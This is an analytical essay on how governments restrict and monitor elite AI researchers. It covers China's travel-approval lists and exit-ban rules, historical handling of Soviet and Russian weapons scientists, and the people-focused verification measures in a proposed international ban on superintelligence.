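The 2025 advice was not a ban. Officials worried about data leaks, stolen technology and foreign companies poaching staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private companies also had to report foreign trips to the authorities, but did not necessarily need permission to go.

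By May 2026, government agencies had begun telling selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed permission to travel. Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, describes them as a mix of start-up founders, researchers and executives. It gives no figures for how many people need permission or how often officials refuse it.

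Officials choose people individually, by judging how important each one is to the country, not only by rank or employer. This avoids much of the trouble of deciding who counts as an AI researcher. A junior engineer with a rare skill could be restricted even if her manager isn't. But nobody outside the government knows the criteria, so researchers can't easily predict whether they will need permission to travel next year, or argue that they shouldn't.

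It is also unclear who approves the trips. Bloomberg's sources mentioned only "relevant authorities". Its reporters sent questions to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which didn't answer, but their asking the ministry doesn't show that it runs the list.

For years China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and state companies keep the passports of their senior managers. In 2023 Reuters described tighter limits on private trips by civil servants and employees of state-linked companies, according to Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*. The new step was to extend travel approval to private companies, where most of China's best AI researchers work.

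In September officials began telling some founders and company heads that their relatives needed approval too, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says the rule covers spouses and children of certain AI and chipmaking executives. The rule may not apply to the family of everyone on the original list, but officials plan to add more people over time. Families of nuclear scientists and others under the older restrictions already face similar limits.

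Bloomberg doesn't give a reason for including relatives. A child is unlikely to know any secrets, so the most likely reason is to make researchers come back by keeping their families in China. The Soviet practice of keeping relatives at home during a scientist's trip had the same effect. The Chinese rule also makes it harder for a family to move abroad first and have the researcher join them later.

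### The Manus founders

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human direction. It started in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in 2025. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment.

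In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. They could still travel inside the country, and nobody had charged them. The account comes from the Financial Times' unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*.

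On 27 April the planning agency announced an order to undo the sale. In August, more than four months after the travel ban began, the Financial Times reported that Beijing intended to lift it once the companies had separated. Xiao had told his staff that he expected to be back in Singapore soon (RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*). Manus became independent again on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji have since left China.

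The ban gave Beijing leverage over a company that had already moved abroad. It's hard to say how much the ban contributed to the outcome, because the government also had legal power over Manus's affiliates in China and could threaten Meta's other interests there. The ban worked only because the founders came when officials summoned them, and it could not stop the engineers who had already left with the company. The next founder summoned from Singapore may well decide to stay there.

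### The published exit rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 841 on 22 July 2026, published it on 31 July and brought it into force on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry or another national department bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they violate rules on export control or on the import and export of technology, and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides the text in English.

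The same article allows bans of six months to three years on people who have broken the law abroad in ways that harm national security. It sets no time limit on bans for violating technology rules, and the government has issued no guidance on how officials should apply the article, as the National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes. Russia's rule, by comparison, set a limit of five years, or ten in exceptional cases.

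Under Article 6, the department must give the person its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Every technology ban concerns a possible danger to the country, so officials could probably use this exception in many cases, and an engineer might learn of the ban only at the airport.

The order doesn't create the approval list that Bloomberg described. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that it introduces no new system of exit approval. The order doesn't allow officials to stop someone only because of their occupation or employer. The people on the list need permission to leave China although nobody has accused them of a violation, and Bloomberg's sources cited no published rule requiring it.

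The government may not need a new rule, because China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets national departments stop people from leaving the country on security grounds. Han Kun sees the order as building on that power. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre, thinks it provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders.

Article 4 of the order requires a violation, so the order is narrower than some news reports suggest. Outlook India, for example, claims that it covers people who merely possess sensitive knowledge. But the text doesn't say that a court must first find the person guilty, so the department that wants the ban can apparently decide for itself that a violation has taken place. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, called the order a "wide remit" in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*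 (2026). He expects outsiders to learn how far it reaches only when officials start using it.

The National Immigration Administration rejects this criticism. It told the state-run Global Times that the order would not affect normal tourism, family visits, study or business trips (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026)). Experts the newspaper consulted compared the order with the American "serious damage" rule on passports. The US Supreme Court upheld a version of that rule in Philip Agee's case.

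The comparison is reasonable for Article 4, since both rules concern a person's conduct, but not for the approval list, which covers people because they are important. Agee could also take his case through independent courts, up to the Supreme Court.

### More AI technology under export control

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, counts 23 that concern AI. The proposal is open for comment for a month, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies.

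One entry would require a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model appeared to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October, though four had passed the parameter threshold. The registration duty already in force also applies when a foreign owner takes control of Chinese technology. In ChinaTalk's reading, a company like Manus could no longer escape Chinese control by moving to Singapore.

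The proposal could affect travel because breaking an export rule is a ground for an exit ban under Article 4. The more AI technology the government controls, the more ways an engineer can break the rules. ChinaTalk notes that it's hard to tell when someone has exported an AI model, since a model isn't a physical object. Han Kun advises companies to ask whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as an export. If a conversation does, a researcher who explains an unpublished training method to a colleague at a conference abroad could be banned from leaving China again after she returns.

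The risk may be small in practice. The proposal exempts technology that is already public, and many Chinese companies publish their models. Companies that release a restricted model openly would get a licence automatically. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor what leaves the country, but he points out that they could later use the same system to delay or block a release.

### Reasons and effects

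Chinese officials have explained the published order but not the approval list. In the official Q&A (machine-translated copy on Webull), they said some people had gone abroad and illegally transferred technology, endangering Chinese industry. They also wanted to stop citizens from being lured abroad to work in gambling and telephone fraud. Trivium, a consultancy quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), saw the order as further evidence that China is serious about keeping technical knowledge at home. Bloomberg gives a similar reason for the approval list and adds that China wants to catch up with the United States.

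Bloomberg also warns that the restrictions may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and may force ambitious engineers to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. The government restricts people once they become important, so anyone who hopes to work abroad has a reason to leave before then. The family rule makes the choice harder, because successful engineers may now lose their children's freedom to travel as well as their own. The controls could therefore keep established researchers in China but drive away some of the young people who would have replaced them.

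Beijing could respond by putting people on the list sooner, but it would then have to guess which students will matter. Many engineers may also stay because Chinese AI companies are strong employers and because US visa limits and investigations have made the United States less welcoming to Chinese scientists.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the rules have made it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit, reduced their researchers' attendance at foreign conferences, or led more young engineers to emigrate. No published figures show any of these effects. The available evidence is about how people feel. A Beijing resident interviewed for *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) began to panic when his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. He was describing public reaction to the published order, and most people who share such warnings will never need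 permission to travel.

Good evidence of the controls' effects may take years to appear. A fall in conference attendance would be fairly easy to measure but hard to interpret, because American visa refusals and companies' own secrecy would also reduce attendance. Departures early in a career would be even harder to detect, since the loss of a 23-year-old who leaves in 2026 may not be noticeable until the 2030s.

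The speed of the change is much better documented. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Beijing took about eighteen months to go from advising researchers against travel to one destination to requiring approval for their families' trips anywhere. It could move that fast partly because it selected a limited group and already had similar rules for nuclear scientists and state executives.

The government wants the people on its list to build more capable AI systems in China, and none of these measures stops anyone from doing AI research. If China joined a ban on superintelligence, the list would help officials find some of the researchers to watch, and the travel rules would keep those people within reach of Chinese police. But officials would also have to find out what the researchers were working on, which the travel controls don't require.

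## What happens when weapons scientists lose their jobs or leave

A ban on superintelligence would put thousands of AI specialists out of work at once, and governments outside the ban might want to hire them. States have dealt with unemployed weapons scientists before. The Soviet Union made German specialists wait for years before they could go home. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid tens of thousands of its scientists to do civilian work, and few are known to have joined foreign weapons programmes. A similar offer to the 5,000 or so technical staff of the leading AI companies might cost about $5 billion a year. The money would probably influence them less than it influenced Russian physicists, many of whom earned under $50 a month.

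### The German specialists' waiting period

In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union brought many German scientists and technicians, not all of them willing, to work on its nuclear programme. Few expected to stay long, and recruits to the reactor laboratory at Obninsk had two-year contracts. In 1948 the authorities put a fence around the site, and two of the Germans declared a strike. Oleynikov isn't sure whether they were protesting against the fence or because their contracts had expired without being honoured. One of the strikers, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, was sentenced to 25 years in labour camps.

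From the start, Soviet officials limited what the Germans could learn. They set up parallel research groups, some mixed and some purely Soviet. The Soviet groups could see the Germans' data but rarely shared their own, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*. In the autumn of 1952 officials took most of the remaining Germans off secret work, gathered them at Sukhumi on the Black Sea and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group went home in March 1955, after about two and a half years of "cooling off", and nearly all the others followed by the end of the year.

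In the CIA's *Soviet Atomic Energy Program at Sunghul and Sukhumi* (1955), which the agency marked as unevaluated, one returning scientist said that he had seen a list in Moscow with a "cooling" schedule for each German. Officials struggled to find topics that were interesting but not secret, and settled on rare-earth metals, zirconium, and germanium and silicon semiconductors. The work started slowly, without a clear plan. The Soviet side cared little about the first two topics, but its interest in semiconductors grew, apparently because they were useful for remote control.

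The wait was meant to make the Germans' knowledge less current. But British and American intelligence had been tracking them since the late 1940s, as Burr (2018) explains in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*. Western agents questioned those who returned and secretly encouraged the ones in East Germany to defect. The CIA used the interviews to write detailed accounts of several Soviet institutes. The information was a few years old, but it was still useful because the agency had known so little.

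Waiting did even less to contain expertise that was more advanced than the rest of the world's. The physicist Gernot Zippe had run Soviet experiments on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope needed for bombs. He went home in 1956 after two years in a transition camp in Kiev, and at a conference the next year he realised how advanced his group's results had been. He filed a patent and later repeated the experiments at the University of Virginia. In August 1960, West Germany made all its centrifuge research secret at the request of the United States.

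A Soviet engineer, Nikolai Sinev, later accused Zippe of borrowing his team's ideas. According to Oleynikov, Sinev said the Soviet Union had not challenged the patent because it wanted to hide that it had the technology. A waiting period works if other people overtake what the scientist knows before it ends. They had not overtaken Zippe, and his work went on to shape enrichment plants in Europe, Japan and, later, Pakistan.

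### Months without pay

Russia's science budget fell about tenfold between 1991 and 1999, according to *Science in the New Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Staff in the closed cities, who had lived better than most Soviet citizens, went months without wages. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who directed the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70 and had been unable to pay his staff, shot himself in his office.

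The best-known attempt to leave as a group was by specialists from the Makeyev design bureau in Miass, in the Urals, which made missiles for submarines. In 1992 Russian officers took a group of them off a plane at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for Pyongyang. Some had apparently already visited North Korea to look at the working conditions. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001) is a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington. Its introduction, by two Carnegie analysts, calls this the only known attempt by a large group.

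The police may not have stopped all the technology from reaching North Korea. In 2010 the country paraded a missile that closely resembled the R-27, an old Makeyev design. Analysts disagree about whether North Korea got drawings, parts, help from engineers or some combination of these.

Vyacheslav Danilenko spent decades at Chelyabinsk-70 and specialised in making tiny diamonds with explosives. After his diamond business in Ukraine failed, he worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert with experience in a nuclear weapons programme had helped Iran with explosives technology. Journalists and outside analysts identified the expert as Danilenko. He denied helping with weapons and said he had worked on diamonds. The same skill could serve either purpose, since making diamonds this way and compressing a bomb's core both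 require precisely timed explosions.

Foreign students could also come to the experts, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) call "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

Most weapons scientists who left their laboratories stayed in Russia and found other work. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, judged that few had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had become traders and handymen. He had helped set up one of the Western aid programmes, so he had reason to take a favourable view, but nobody has since documented a large exodus from Russia.

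### Paying scientists to do civilian work

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Teams of former weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, usually with a foreign partner, and the centre paid them directly so that institute directors couldn't keep the money. It approved its first projects in 1994. By about 2010 it had committed more than $800 million to roughly 2,700 projects, and more than 70,000 people had worked on at least one. The funding, which also covered equipment, averaged about $11,000 per person over sixteen years.

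Participants typically got between $20 and $35 a day, tax-free. At the lower rate, three days' work paid more than most staff in the nuclear cities earned in a month. But much of the work was part-time, and congressional auditors at GAO reported in 2001 that the State Department had no way to check what the scientists did with the rest of their time, or after a project ended. An assessment published by the National Academies Press warned that the ISTC could not prevent determined espionage, and that "one or two" people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage.

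The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme that paired weapons institutes with American laboratories and companies. It had spent $63.5 million by June 1998, but GAO found that only 37% had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest had gone to the department's own laboratories. In 2007 GAO examined 97 of the programme's projects and found that more than half of the 6,450 scientists on them had never claimed weapons experience. Although the programme was meant to draw people away from weapons institutes, officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

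The United States and Russia agreed the Nuclear Cities Initiative in September 1998 to create permanent civilian jobs in the closed cities. Congress gave it $15 million for the first year and $7.5 million for the second. By December 2000 it had spent about $15.9 million, 70% of it in the United States, and employed about 370 people, many of them part-time. That is about $43,000 per person, although some of the money went on start-up costs. GAO recommended merging it with the Department of Energy's other programme. The agreement lapsed in 2003 after a dispute over legal liability, and the last projects ended in 2006.

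The ISTC was meant to pay weapons scientists until the Russian economy recovered, which took much longer than its founders expected. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to start businesses in remote towns that outsiders needed a permit to enter, and few investors were interested. By 2010, when Russia announced that it would leave the ISTC, the Russian nuclear industry could pay its own staff again.

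### Two surveys of willingness to work abroad

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who studied migration, surveyed specialists in five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises, including the one in Miass. More than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, and 89% of the experts said their living conditions had worsened since 1992.

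| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Would like to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |
| Would work in another country's military industry | not reported | 21% |

Tikhonov also found that 6% of the nuclear experts were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent said "the main thing is that I should be paid money". The nuclear specialists were more likely than the missile specialists to need a second job but less likely to want to leave, so hardship alone doesn't explain who wanted to go. The missile specialists may have found a move abroad easier to imagine because their enterprises were in or near open cities. The survey questions may also have differed between the two groups.

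The second survey, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), was designed to test whether Western grants affected scientists' willingness to work in "rogue" states. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. About a fifth of all respondents said they would consider working in a rogue state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among grant recipients and 25% among the others, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball.

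If the 602 had been a random sample, the gap of 13 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The true margin is wider because colleagues at the same institute tend to answer alike. The gap is still probably real, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have foreign contacts and good prospects already, and those who are comfortable with American colleagues may not want to live in North Korea. Ball and Gerber found that Russian grants made no such difference, which suggests that talent alone doesn't explain the result, though an existing preference for the West still might.

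Other evidence shows more clearly that grants can keep people in research. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros offered small grants to Soviet-trained scientists with at least three publications since 1988. Those who just qualified later published far more, and were more likely to stay in science, than those who just missed the cut-off. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the grants probably caused the difference. But a scientist who stays in research could still join a weapons programme.

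The State Department paid for Ball and Gerber's survey to evaluate its own aid. The Russian nuclear ministry refused them access to its institutes, so their sample left out the people who designed nuclear weapons. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than the rest. Younger scientists were more willing than older ones. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later article based on the survey, reports that younger scientists also felt less responsibility to society for their work. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

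Saying one would consider a job is much easier than moving a family to Iran. If a fifth of the roughly 2,000 Soviet specialists who knew weapon design in detail had gone, 400 would have left, and far fewer cases are publicly known. The danger may still have been real, because Russia continued to restrict travel by people who knew secrets and its security service watched them. Anyone who had already accepted a foreign offer would also have had good reason to lie to a sociologist. The answers are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how many people will leave.

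### A. Q. Khan's return to Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had a secure job when he took enrichment technology home. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for an engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company whose centrifuges drew heavily on Zippe's. In 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. That autumn he spent 16 days at Urenco's Dutch plant, translating secret documents on an advanced German centrifuge.

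A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan. In October 1975 the firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work. In December he went to Pakistan on what he called a holiday and resigned from there. The following year he took charge of a new enrichment laboratory, which later moved to Kahuta, near Islamabad. He had brought designs and the names of European suppliers, and wrote to former colleagues for help. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

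Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he confessed on television in 2004.

A job programme would not have kept A. Q. Khan in Amsterdam, because he was well paid and acted at least partly out of patriotism. Taking him off sensitive work limited what more he could learn, but it may also have prompted him to leave. He was a metallurgist, not a centrifuge designer, and to build Pakistan's enrichment plant he needed other Pakistani engineers, thousands of imported parts and a government willing to pay for years of failures. An AI researcher who left for a country outside a ban would be similarly dangerous if that country had a large supply of chips and a project for her to join.

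### The American rule on work for Chinese chip plants

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or make chips at Chinese plants that produced advanced ones. For processors, "advanced" meant a manufacturing process of about 16 nanometres or better, and memory chips had separate limits. The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone in the United States. It relied on an existing power to stop Americans from assisting foreign weapons programmes. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

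Within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from the Chinese memory manufacturer YMTC, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them resigned or moved to other work. Gerald Yin, who runs the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, stayed and gave up his US citizenship.

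The department narrowed the rule a year later, exempting most Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in friendly countries. The rule still restricted people employed by Chinese companies, but it no longer applied to engineers at firms like ASML. Other rules already covered those firms' exports.

The rule's effect on Chinese chipmaking is hard to measure. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so the rule did not stop advanced production. But SMIC had been making some 7-nanometre chips before the rule took effect. The United States restricted equipment sales at the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of losing American staff from that of losing American machines.

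The rule is a better model for AI than a travel ban, because it still lets an American engineer visit Shanghai or take a job there in another industry. It also shows that the United States can forbid a kind of work without first making it secret. But it covers immigrants only while they live in the country or keep a green card. Foreign staff of American AI companies who went home for good could do the forbidden work unless their own governments adopted a similar rule.

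### The cost of paying AI researchers to change fields

Nobody publishes the combined payroll of the 5,000 technical staff. Top American companies often pay mostly in shares, and OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Staff at Chinese companies, perhaps a fifth of the total, generally earn much less. An average of $1 million a year is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

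| Yearly pay per person | Cost per year | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000, similar to a senior software job elsewhere | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| $1 million, central guess | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| $2 million | $10 billion | $100 billion |

At the central guess, one year would cost about six times what the ISTC committed in its first sixteen years. The wealthy governments that would have to lead a ban could afford it. They might not need to match current pay, because a ban would remove much of the demand behind it. Researchers who could no longer work on frontier models would compare the offer with an ordinary software job, so the lowest row may be closer to the real cost. Governments could also leave out people who found other work without help.

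Paying the top researchers would cost much more per person. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. Paying $25 million a year to each of the 150 people who might be able to lead a frontier project would cost $3.75 billion a year, three-quarters as much as paying all 5,000 the average. A foreign government would also try hardest to recruit these 150 people, and it might need only a few of them.

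Employers already pay some AI researchers not to work. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year if they agree not to work for a competitor. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, doesn't enforce such agreements. A ban would leave researchers in Zippe's position for as long as it lasted, which Scher and colleagues expect could be decades, so a year's wait would achieve little.

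The payments would also have to fund the right kind of work. Many of the jobs that best suit these researchers, such as making existing AI systems cheaper to run, would keep their skills fresh and might overlap with restricted research, much as Danilenko's work on diamonds overlapped with bomb design. Moving them into biology or climate modelling would be safer but would waste more of what they know. If a government paid them only for part-time work, it would need some way to learn what they did the rest of the week, the same problem GAO found at the ISTC.

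Money would probably have less influence on AI researchers than it had on Russian weapons scientists. A grant of a few hundred dollars could decide whether a Russian physicist in the 1990s fed his family, while many senior AI researchers could retire on their savings. Deferred pay might give them more reason to comply than a salary would. If a researcher earned $1 million a year but received half of it only after ten years without a violation, she would have $5 million to lose by the end. Even that would do little to stop someone acting out of conviction, as Khan and Fuchs did.

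## What a ban on superintelligence would require of researchers

The most detailed proposal for a ban on superintelligence would make some AI research illegal and have American and Chinese officials interview the people best able to do it. Its sections on research don't propose guarded towns or a general ban on travel. In the United States, a ban on sharing research would raise a constitutional question that the courts nearly settled in 1979 but left open. The proposal relies on only a few people being able to advance the field, and that scarcity will matter less if companies keep handing research over to AI systems.

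### What the draft agreement would prohibit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement covers research in two articles. Article VIII restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, which inspectors might not find. It also includes better AI chips and better ways of making them, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

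An international office called the Research Controls division would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would be unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

That condition would be hard to apply. The inventors of the transformer were working on a particular application, machine translation, and tested their design mainly by translating English into German and French. An official reviewing the project in 2017 would probably have approved it. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

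If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the agreement's technical body could also change the definition of restricted research immediately, for thirty days. Keeping the change any longer would require approval from an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A researcher might therefore have to stop a lawful project overnight and learn a month later that she could resume it.

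Governments would also have to stop people from helping with prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this rule broad because a company in one country could hire an engineer in another to run chips in a third, and each government might claim the research was happening elsewhere.

Another part of the draft would make secret inventions less useful. Anyone planning a medium-sized training run, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, would have to show inspectors the code and use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. An inventor with a few hidden chips could still find a better method, but could not openly test it on a large cluster. Inspectors would check the code, so this rule would not require surveillance of the inventor.

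### How governments would check on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would assign a domestic agency to get to know researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what is prohibited, and punish violations. Penalties would have to be proportionate but severe enough to deter. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

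The article lists three ways for countries to check on one another, and leaves the details for later. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it, and track where they are employed. They could also place auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI or whose lawful work is hard to tell apart from restricted research. The United States already does something similar with nuclear power, stationing two inspectors at each commercial plant.

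An official from the researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. This would protect an American engineer from a hostile Chinese interviewer, but a Chinese engineer could hardly reveal a secret state project with a Chinese official in the room. United Nations weapons inspectors had this problem in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to question Iraqi scientists without government observers and to take the scientists and their families abroad. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that 10 had accepted the team's terms. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme, so even scientists with nothing to hide were afraid to talk alone.

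Tracking employment may work better, because a secret project would have to take people away from jobs where others would notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. An inspector could look for similar disappearances, such as thirty well-known researchers leaving their companies in one summer and giving vague accounts of their new jobs. A government could get around this by recruiting people who were never well known, or by having researchers keep their official jobs and do the secret work on the side.

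Article IX also covers accidental discoveries. Someone who stumbled on a much more efficient training method while doing lawful work would report it through a secure channel, and officials would try to contain it. But the domestic agency would have to share the report with the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. Another article requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. So the two governments most able to exploit a dangerous discovery would be among the first to hear about it.

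The draft relies heavily on whistleblowers. Article X would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family, and would cancel any secrecy contract that prevented the report. Countries would have to offer whistleblowers asylum and documents for safe travel, and restricting a whistleblower's movements would break the agreement. These travel protections are nearly the reverse of Soviet exit permission. A country that stopped its AI researchers from leaving, so that they couldn't take their skills elsewhere, would also trap the people most likely to report a secret project.

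If a tip seemed credible, a member could ask for an inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But the Council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a country can't refuse such an inspection, but no member has ever asked for one.

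### How well the precedents fit

Scher and colleagues support these articles with a long list of precedents, many of them nuclear. They rely most on Restricted Data, because it can cover an idea that a private person has without government help. They also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application or even use the invention. Both apply to people who never took a government job and leave the government free to develop the idea itself.

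Two wartime examples fit a ban less well. American and British teams captured German nuclear scientists in 1945, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union, and the United States then hired German rocket engineers. Scher and colleagues take the second case as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. But the engineers were willing to keep building rockets, while a state enforcing a ban would have to pay researchers to give up the work they were best at.

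The closest match comes from biology, where scientists paused some of their own research because they feared the results. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they replaced the pause with safety guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The pause lasted only about eight months, and most of the experiments went ahead once there were rules for doing them safely, but nobody yet knows how to write such rules for superintelligence.

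### Scher's ranking of measures aimed at people

In June 2026, Scher followed the draft with a list of 28 ways to check whether countries were obeying a ban on research. He sorted them by target and ranked the measures in each group by roughly judging their benefits and drawbacks, leaving out the least promising ideas. Many of the measures concern chips, code or trained models. The table shows five that target people.

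| Measure | Target | Rank in its group | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Secret projects | 1st of 8 | US rewards for reporting financial fraud |
| Interviews | Secret projects | 4th of 8 | Chemical weapons inspections |
| Polygraphs and other lie detection | Secret projects | 7th of 8 | CIA and National Security Agency staff tests |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Declared organisations | 3rd of 12 | Corporate security software |
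| Controlled workplaces | Declared organisations | 12th of 12 | Secure rooms for intelligence work |

The measure most like Los Alamos, having researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices, comes last in its group. Scher would use it only if monitoring software proved too easy to evade. The catalogue doesn't include closed cities or travel bans. The draft agreement mentions visa bans, trade restrictions and frozen assets as sanctions to try before sabotage or military force.

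Protecting whistleblowers comes first because it costs little, intrudes on nobody and can expose projects that inspectors don't know exist. The American programme that Scher and colleagues take as a model pays informants 10% to 30% of the money that regulators collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that runs a secret AI project won't pay a fine that could fund such rewards, so member countries would have to fund them themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that some governments might see the rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

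The polygraph's low rank fits its poor record in finding rare spies. Scher would still support research into better lie detection, and would test both researchers and any officials who might know about a secret project. He argues that even a weak signal could be a reason to look further. The monitoring software is more familiar, because many companies already record what employees do on their work computers. Oversight of the records by foreign inspectors would be new, though automated tools could do most of the reading and show the inspectors only suspected violations. The software would not record what researchers do on personal laptops at home.

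Scher expects the law itself to do more than any of these checks. He guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Tadepalli's central estimates give a rough idea of what that would mean. They are that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and by a factor of 2.1 with each doubling of cumulative research effort. Together they imply that cumulative effort grows by a factor of about 2.35 a year. Another year of research at the present pace, with no further growth in that pace, would add about 86% to the cumulative total.

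At a tenth of that pace, five years would add only about 43% to the total, and AI would become about 1.5 times as efficient, compared with about 100 times if research kept growing as before. Even if effort fell only by half, AI would become only about 3.4 times as efficient. So a research ban that many people broke could still protect a limit on computing for a good while. But Tadepalli's relationship may not hold when research shrinks, and those who broke the ban might be more talented or determined than average.

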